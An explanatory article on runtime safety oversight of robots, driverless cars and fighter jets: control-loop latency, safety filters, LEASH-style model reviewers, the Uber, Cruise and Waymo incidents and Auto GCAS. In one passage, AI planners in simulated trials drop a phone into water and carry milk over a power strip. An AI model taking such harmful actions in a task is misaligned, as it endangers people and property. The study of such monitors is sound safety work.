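# Runtime oversight of robots and vehicles when there is no time to ask a slower model

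## Why a control loop cannot wait for a large model

Runtime oversight means checking a machine's actions while it operates, rather than testing it beforehand or investigating an accident afterwards. Software that answers questions or writes code can usually wait while a second model or a person reviews a proposed action. Robots, drones, aircraft and driverless cars seldom can. They run a control loop, repeatedly reading the sensors, deciding what to do and commanding the motors. Each pass through the loop, called a control step, commonly lasts between one and fifty milliseconds. A large language model or a human supervisor may need a second or more to judge a single action. In one second, a robot running at 50 Hz (20 milliseconds per step) issues another fifty commands, and its surroundings change.

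### The layers of a modern robot

Designers handle the mismatch by dividing control among components that run at different speeds. A planner, often a language model that also accepts images, breaks a request such as "clear the table" into subtasks. The motion policy below it is today usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A motor controller then converts the policy's target positions into commands for each joint and keeps the robot upright.

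In February 2025, the American robot maker Figure announced *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots. It pairs a vision-language model of 7 billion parameters, running at 7 to 9 Hz, with a motion policy of 80 million parameters, running at 200 Hz. The large model keeps overwriting a list of numbers that encodes the current goal, and the small one reads the latest version without waiting for the next. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from early 2026, describes an additional network of 10 million parameters that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz.

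Google DeepMind divides the work similarly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that chooses the steps of a task and hands the motor work to a separate VLA model, so the robot can keep moving while the planner computes the next step. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the company's earlier VLA, which ran its main network in a data centre and took about 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a command, but still controlled its robot at 50 Hz.

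That last figure is possible because the model returns a batch of future commands, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out while the model prepares another. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives the chunk size for that company's own VLAs as 50 actions, or one second of movement. A robot can therefore receive 50 commands a second while new decisions arrive far less often. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, also distinguish controller frequency from reasoning speed, and their tests show how large the gap can be. When OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra steered a simulated walking robot, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused its physics during every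 call.

### What a delay costs in distance

A moving robot keeps travelling during latency, the time between sending a query to a component and receiving its answer. At 2 m/s, a fast walk, the robot covers 10 cm in a 50-millisecond control step and 2 m during a one-second wait. If it can brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 0.5 m to stop. It therefore needs 60 cm of clear floor if a check takes 50 milliseconds, and 2.5 m if the check takes one second.

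| Delay | Typical source | Distance at 2 m/s, before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | One step of a balance controller at 1 kHz | 2 mm |
| 5 ms | One step of a motion policy at 200 Hz | 1 cm |
| 50 ms | One step of a slower control loop | 10 cm |
| 108 ms | One call to a VLA model on a nearby server | 22 cm |
| 250 ms | Camera image to command through a data centre | 50 cm |
| 1 s | A short answer from a large model | 2 m |
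| 20 s | A considered safety verdict from a general-purpose model | 40 m |

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the 108-millisecond average in the table, measured on a robot running at 50 Hz. During such a call, the robot carries out about five actions from the old chunk, so the first five actions of the new chunk are obsolete when it arrives. The method treats the five actions from the old chunk as fixed and trains the model to continue smoothly from them, for delays of up to ten control steps, or 200 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence tested an earlier version on six tasks. Robots using it worked just as fast with 200 milliseconds of artificial delay added, and they struck matches and plugged in network cables with delays above 300 milliseconds.

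These are good results for smoothness, but they do not help the robot detect anything sooner. If a hand enters the workspace just after the camera takes its picture, no command in the next chunk accounts for it, and the last actions of a one-second chunk can be based on a picture nearly a second old. A reviewer that needed a second to approve each chunk would take as long as the chunk itself.

### Why a faster or a local model narrows the gap without closing it

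One obstacle to making the checker faster is that language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before, and a model that reasons before it answers generates many more of them. Cutting the reasoning saves time but tends to worsen judgement. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports and found what they call a latency gap, meaning that the small, fast models that would fit on a robot generally judged danger worse than their larger counterparts. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. In a separate test, where models had to point to objects a robot could safely handle, extra thinking time reduced violations, most of all for small models.

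Those models are now more than a year old, and a newer kind partly avoids the problem. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a safety layer for robot arms that general-purpose models control directly. With GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks. They switched to decision models, which return a score for a fixed question and write no text. With GPT-6 Astra as planner, harm occurred in 11.23% of simulated runs without the safety layer and in none of 276 with it, with either reviewer. However, 88.41% of runs ended in safe success with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, compared with 80.80% with the decision models.

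The fast reviewer added about four seconds to runs that averaged 245 seconds. That delay mattered little because the planner was already taking minutes and the arm could hold still during a check. A car in traffic or a drone in wind cannot pause like this. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that a correct safety decision may be useless if computing it takes too long.

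Other parts of the system also add delay. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) describes a system whose fast correction network takes 1.95 milliseconds, while the full path from camera to motor takes 71. Capturing the image and delivering it to the software accounts for 62 of those, and eliminating the network's computation time would save less than 3% of the total. The proportions vary between robots. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports 61.6 milliseconds for the model, about 50 for getting an image from the primary camera into the computer, and 15 between sending a command and seeing the arm respond.

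Running the model on the robot is worthwhile because it removes the network delay. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) considers network delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds with control steps of 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the robot may act on information up to ten steps old. For that reason, the system it proposes keeps the safety check on the robot's side. A dropped connection is worse, since the delay has no upper limit. Google DeepMind offers a VLA model that runs locally, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents as the choice for robots that must work without network delay or an internet connection. But a local model has to fit the computer on board, and its speed depends heavily on the computer and software. In *vla.cpp* (2026), the same VLA policy took from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds per request across four set-ups.

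Averages also hide the slow calls, which matter most for safety. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) reports a VLA controller that took 166 milliseconds per call on average, but more than 202 milliseconds on one call in twenty. At six calls a second, a call that slow occurs about every three seconds. The controller had a graphics card to itself, and the timings covered only 120 calls, far too few to reveal a stall that happens once in ten thousand. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the longest possible delay, which may be unknown for a large model on shared hardware.

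A model that answers quickly can also misjudge the timing of events. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, when asked to find the moment in a video when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels almost two metres in that time. The model can still be useful for oversight, and it halts a humanoid when a person comes near. However, its official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it in safety-critical work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends a layered approach for the company's local VLA, with a reasoning model to judge meaning, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and manage balance and force, and safety functions built for the particular hardware.

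### The safety filter and the safe set

The fast layer of such a scheme usually contains a safety filter, which sits between the main controller and the motors. The main controller proposes a nominal command, the action it would take without the filter. The filter passes the command, alters it or replaces it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a classic arrangement called Simplex. A monitor tracks the system's state, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a simpler controller, which engineers have verified in advance, takes over when it does. That controller's action is the fallback, which may be braking, climbing or kneeling, depending on the machine.

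The rule has to step in while the robot can still avoid harm. The safe set is the collection of all states, speeds included, from which the robot can stay out of harm indefinitely. Take the robot from before, heading for a wall at 2 m/s and able to stop in half a metre. Once it is 30 cm from the wall, no command can prevent a collision, even though it has touched nothing. The same robot standing still 5 cm from the wall is in no danger, so a minimum distance alone is not enough to decide when to step in.

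To keep the robot inside the safe set, the filter only has to look a short way ahead. Suppose the control step is 50 milliseconds. At each step, the filter calculates where the nominal command would put the robot one step later, in this case 10 cm nearer the wall. If at least half a metre would remain, the filter passes the command through. Otherwise the robot brakes immediately, while it can still stop in time. A robot that starts inside the safe set and never leaves it never hits the wall, however long it runs and whatever its nominal commands are. The filter needs two numbers, distance and speed, and doesn't need the reason for a command. The difficult work of finding which states are safe and checking that the fallback succeeds from all of them happens before the robot moves.

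The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the robot. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the robot needs a metre to stop, and a filter that still assumes half a metre will intervene too late. Old sensor data also reduce the safety margin. An image that is 62 milliseconds old shows the robot 12 cm further from the wall than it is.

### Three questions a check may ask

"Is this safe?" can mean several things, and a check that answers one of them may have nothing to offer on the others.

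The wall problem is deciding whether a movement is safe, and it comes up at every control step. A small program can solve it in time because it concerns positions, speeds and forces.

*Is this task acceptable?* Zhu and colleagues point out that a collision-free path may still end with an electronic device in water. In their trials, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of simulated water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Limits on speed or distance would not have prevented either action, because the danger lay in what the objects were. There is often time to ask a slower model this question before the arm moves, but the answer can change during the movement. In one test task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. LEASH therefore pauses for another check just before the gripper opens or a container tips, but it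 does not yet cover other hazards that arise during a long movement.

When xAI's Grok 4.7 controlled a physical arm, LEASH reduced harmful runs from ten in thirteen to five. Part of the harm came from unsteady motion rather than bad choices, with the arm striking the table and its own wrist camera. A judge that evaluates tasks does not reliably catch such failures.

A safety filter also depends on the robot's picture of the world being right. If the filter computes with a wall 60 cm away when the wall is really 30 cm away, it will let the robot drive on and hit the wall without breaking any rule. Checking the command more carefully cannot reveal the mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that a perception component should accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the evidence for it, an estimate of its own uncertainty and the conditions under which the label holds, and that it should report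 "unknown" when those conditions fail. The filter can then keep a wider margin or go to its fallback early, provided that the uncertainty estimate is reliable.

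## Three road incidents with a delay to verify, a harmful fallback and a queue for remote help

When a driverless car's software is unsure what to do, it usually waits briefly to verify a hazard, carries out a fallback that engineers approved in advance, or stops and asks a person. Each of these responses has contributed to harm on public roads, in incidents for which investigators or the companies published detailed timelines. The delays that mattered ranged from a twentieth of a second to most of an hour.

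### Tempe, March 2018: one second to verify

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

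| Time before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman; the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her; the label changes to unknown object, assumed to be standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.8 mph | The label switches between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The label changes to bicycle |
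| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The employee turns the steering wheel |

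Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's software withheld braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber called this "action suppression". During that second, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, unless the employee took over first. Nothing alerted her when the delay began.

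Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to guard against false alarms, in which the system would report a hazard that did not exist and make the car manoeuvre violently. The worry was reasonable. Suppose a perception system checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an emergency once in 100,000 checks. The car would brake hard for no reason about every three hours, perhaps with a lorry close behind. If most of those errors last only a few frames, the system can filter them out by waiting a second and checking again.

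The same wait delays every true alarm by a second. It also came at the worst time, because it applied to hard braking but not gentle braking, and a car needs to brake hard when it has little time left.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second delay mattered in Tempe. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, and it covered nearly 19 of them during that second. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so under Uber's limits the car could no longer stop in time, but it could have hit the pedestrian more slowly. The impact speed depends on the limit on how quickly braking could build up, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need more than a second to reach full force. With that limit, a rough calculation ignoring any lag in the brakes gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, so removing the delay alone would have helped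 fairly little. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low twenties.

The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The car had 22 metres available, so it could have stopped in time only if the brakes had responded instantly.

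Another rule made the one-second delay more dangerous. When the delay ended, the software calculated whether the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision. If so, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the designers had not provided for hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The delay could therefore make an avoidable collision unavoidable, and the car would then not brake hard at all.

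That left the employee, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. In a later test at the same spot and hour, a police officer driving the car could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet (194 metres), so an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But the design relied on her to notice an emergency by herself, and the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact.

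The obvious alternative is to brake first and verify while braking. The Volvo already had a system that did so, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

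After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in steps and then removed it, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's system running alongside its own. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence for braking first at higher speeds. At 45 mph, a false alarm could cause a serious rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed hard braking.

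A compromise is to brake partially during the check. Once the brakes reach half the permitted force, a car slows by about 8 mph in a second, and it can release the brakes if the hazard proves false. Waiting is also acceptable if the machine has a way to escape throughout the delay, as a drone described later does.

Better perception would have gained more time than any of these rules. Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, which kept an object's history when the label changed. In the simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, so the car would not have needed an emergency manoeuvre.

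### San Francisco, October 2023: a pull-over after a collision

A fallback can do harm even when the car carries it out exactly as programmed. The usual fallback for a driverless car is to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stopped state for when the car cannot or should not continue. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the industry's defining document requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

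On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then ran over her, stopped, and a moment later drove on with her underneath. In January 2024, Cruise filed the results of an outside investigation with the California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data.

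| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph; the Cruise car, one lane over, is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is about 6.5 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the system records a side impact |
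| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations puts the car into a fault mode, which orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 6 metres further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

The harm resulted from Cruise's collision software misjudging where the car had been hit. The software estimated the severity of an impact partly from its location, which it took from the tracking data recorded just before contact. At that moment the pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered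 a programmed pullover to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

Exponent found that Cruise's collision response treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Better recognition of people would therefore not have stopped the pull-over as long as the position was wrong.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to pull over any further. An error in its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software concluded that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car had stopped at 1.78 seconds, which was far better for the woman underneath than what followed, but it moved again to reach an approved stopping place.

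Several signals contradicted the side-impact classification. The left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. One wheel was spinning against resistance. A monitor for faults in the car itself, which had no information about a person, finally stopped the car after detecting odd wheel rotation. Without the monitor, by Quinn Emanuel's account, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

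Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, partway through the manoeuvre. According to interview notes, one of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to confirm the account. In any case, the car had restarted a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene.

Koopman argues that a car which has probably just struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move again without at least approval from remote staff. In this case, such a rule would very likely have prevented the dragging, and the wait might have been short because the staff were connected within seconds. Exponent's own standard supports this rule, since an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

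The rule also has drawbacks. A car that stays put after every suspected collision may be standing in fast traffic, where another vehicle can hit it, or blocking an ambulance. Pulling over is meant to prevent this. Staying put also wouldn't free a person trapped under a wheel. And each time the software reports a collision that never happened, the car blocks a lane and the remote centre gets a call.

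A narrower rule would stop the car whenever its wheels meet resistance whose cause the software cannot identify. The car could then have stopped when its wheels spun at 3.8 seconds, before the fault mode began, though cars would also stop for ice, potholes and kerbs. Stopping is at least an option for a car, unlike for a walking robot in mid-stride or an aircraft in flight.

Exponent and Koopman disagree somewhat about whether the car could have avoided the initial impact. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian completely, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses that stopping in time was physically possible, and that the car had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan on converging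 paths without treating a crash between them as a possibility. Exponent's deadline leaves no time to recognise someone who has just fallen into the lane, so the car could have avoided her completely only by anticipating danger in the next lane. Even without that foresight, earlier braking might have made the impact less severe.

Most of the official penalties resulted from how Cruise handled the aftermath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day, but its representatives did not mention it. They relied on a video that some regulators may not have seen properly because of connection problems. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and did not find that staff had set out to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said it updated the software and filed a voluntary recall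 that November. The company later agreed to a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, according to Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). It also accepted a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement for submitting a false report to that agency, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2024).

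### San Francisco, December 2025: a queue for remote help

Asking a person before moving might have helped in the Cruise case, but two years later this rule ran into a different problem. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it proceeds. The staff answer a question about the scene but do not drive the car.

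For a single car, this precaution adds only a few seconds at a junction where traffic is already slow, and a person catches the occasional misreading. Waymo (2026) stated in a later filing to the California regulator that its cars wait until remote staff have dealt with the request, which usually happens promptly. The filing describes no time limit after which a waiting car does something else.

Waymo's cars first reached unlit traffic signals around noon, and the company said they had no notable difficulty with them early in the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help began to rise well above their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at unlit junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began trying to park its cars or return them to their depots faster.

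The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other cases staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Going by Waymo's figures, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) was counting stops when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

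According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. Seven reports described stalled cars blocking public transport, with one transit vehicle held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

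A remote centre can serve many cars with few people because the cars normally get into difficulty at different times. In a power cut, every car in the area meets the same unusual sight on the same evening, so a procedure that works for one car can fail for hundreds. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, so the numbers here are invented. If ten people each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute, and at 15 requests a minute hardly anyone waits. At 25 a minute, a quarter more than they can answer, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person.

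Even if requests fall back to 15 a minute, the ten people need another half hour to clear the backlog of 150 cars. A similar delay may explain why most of the reports the city received came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars heading to a depot also still had to get through the dark junctions.

Waiting cars can also create new requests by blocking the road for others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require releasing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. If staff answer requests strictly in order of arrival, the car at the front of a jam could be left waiting while they try to help the cars it is blocking.

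Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman calling the jam an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, although part of what needed managing was that the software let the cars wait indefinitely. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city was running its emergency operations centre and dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

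Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its filing describes two changes already in place. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send. SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026 also lists more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. Waymo apologised for the disruption at that hearing.

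Marking a region addresses the cause, since one human judgement replaces hundreds of identical ones. But a wrong or outdated mark could mislead every car in the district, rather than the one car affected when a person misjudges a single junction. If power returns street by street, cars need to notice working signals despite the mark. Cars that drive more decisively through dark junctions will also make some errors that a confirmation check would have caught.

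Another solution would be to limit the wait for remote help. After, say, 30 seconds, a car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed with care. The risk is probably higher than the 7,000 successful crossings suggest, because cars ask for help when their software is unsure, and the cases left waiting are likely to be harder than the average crossing. Sending the car to the kerb instead would keep the junction clear, but the car would have to move unsupervised while its software was uncertain, as in the Cruise crash.

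Waymo could also limit the number of cars in an affected area to what its remote staff can handle. If it had withdrawn cars in the early afternoon, fewer would have been waiting at 5 p.m., but people would have lost a means of transport during an emergency. Extra staff would avoid that loss, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

Regulators have not settled who should decide such trade-offs. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation. At a regulatory conference in January 2026, reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing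 first responders. The company released its count of stops three weeks later. In February the city asked the state to require emergency plans from every operator, with joint exercises to test them and stricter requirements for larger fleets. It also wants the duration of each stop and its location, which would show whether the car was blocking an emergency route.

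## How Auto GCAS takes over a fighter jet at the last safe moment

Uber's test car waited a second to rule out a false alarm, and by then it could no longer stop in time. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on some US Air Force fighters also waits, but it calculates how long it can wait and still avoid a crash. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, flies a short recovery and hands control back to the pilot. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

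Auto GCAS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, or may have lost track of which way is up, which happens easily in cloud. In a hard turn, g-forces can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company's page *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

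### Predicting the escape

Throughout a flight, Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's current position and motion, along with a model of its performance, to predict the path it would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. The system compares this path with a stored map of the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes the system as scanning the digital terrain around both the current and the projected position. The pilot keeps control as long as the recovery would clear the ground, however steep the dive. The system takes over when any further delay would make the recovery fail.

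The recovery hardly varies. The jet rolls upright until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. The pilot gets a prompt first and can override the system.

As a rough calculation, suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (about 490 knots). After subtracting gravity, about 4 g of the 5 g pull is left to bend the flight path upwards. The jet then follows an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses some 470 metres before it is level. If it starts upside down and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses another 265 metres first. The last safe moment therefore comes about 730 metres above the ground, plus a margin for error. The jet loses 177 metres with each second of delay, so if a supervisor needed a second to approve the recovery, the request would have to arrive 177 metres higher.

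### Why preventing collisions comes last

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the jet or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must remain free to fly low, fire at ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
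3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because a system that put it first would intervene early and often. That would make low flying impossible and give pilots good reason to switch the system off. There is also little sense in a recovery that avoids a hill by putting the aircraft into a spin.

Waiting until the last moment helps meet the second requirement, because most pilots in a worrying dive will pull out by themselves. Unlike Uber's one-second delay, this wait shortens to zero as the aircraft loses the height it needs to recover.

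Because Auto GCAS acts at the last moment, it has little height in reserve if the jet rolls more slowly than predicted or the map is slightly wrong. Before the Air Force fitted the system widely, its testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups across 103 flights without a failure.

### The 2016 save

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. Within seconds the jet fell from more than three miles (about 5 km) to under 4,400 feet (1.3 km). The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called "Two recover" over the radio three times from another aircraft. According to Shapiro, the student was less than four seconds from death. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports what appears to be the same flight, dating it to 5 May and describing the pilot as from an allied nation.

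According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a blackout of this kind lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 seconds to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to climb. Lockheed Martin says the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. O'Sullivan learned what had happened only after landing, from the recording of the student's head-up display.

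The instructor had seen the danger and had a working radio, but he could only speak to the student, who could not hear him. The Navy's Super Hornets have had a similar weakness. Their existing system warns of terrain and shows how to avoid it, which helps only a pilot who is awake and able to respond.

### Saves and misses

The latest dated count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. Spatial disorientation was the most common cause of these near-crashes. Lockheed Martin's undated count is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. If those are the same 12 F-16s, the three single-seat F-22s bring the total to 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.

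These counts include only successes, so they do not give a success rate. A similar omission helped delay Auto GCAS. Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped after an analysis of crash data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had received did not include the flying hours needed to calculate crash rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

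The research laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain, but it does not list the kinds it would miss. Auto GCAS could miss one if the jet lost its navigation data, because it needs the jet's position to compare its path with a map. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The pilot ejected safely. Investigators mainly blamed the navigation unit, so the crash is not a proven miss by Auto GCAS. A terrain map also does not show other aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the government developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions, and a third that combines the two.

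More air forces and services are adopting such systems. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic-warfare variant. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract for a system that takes over an F-16 in danger of crashing, even if the pilot is unconscious.

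### The Simplex architecture

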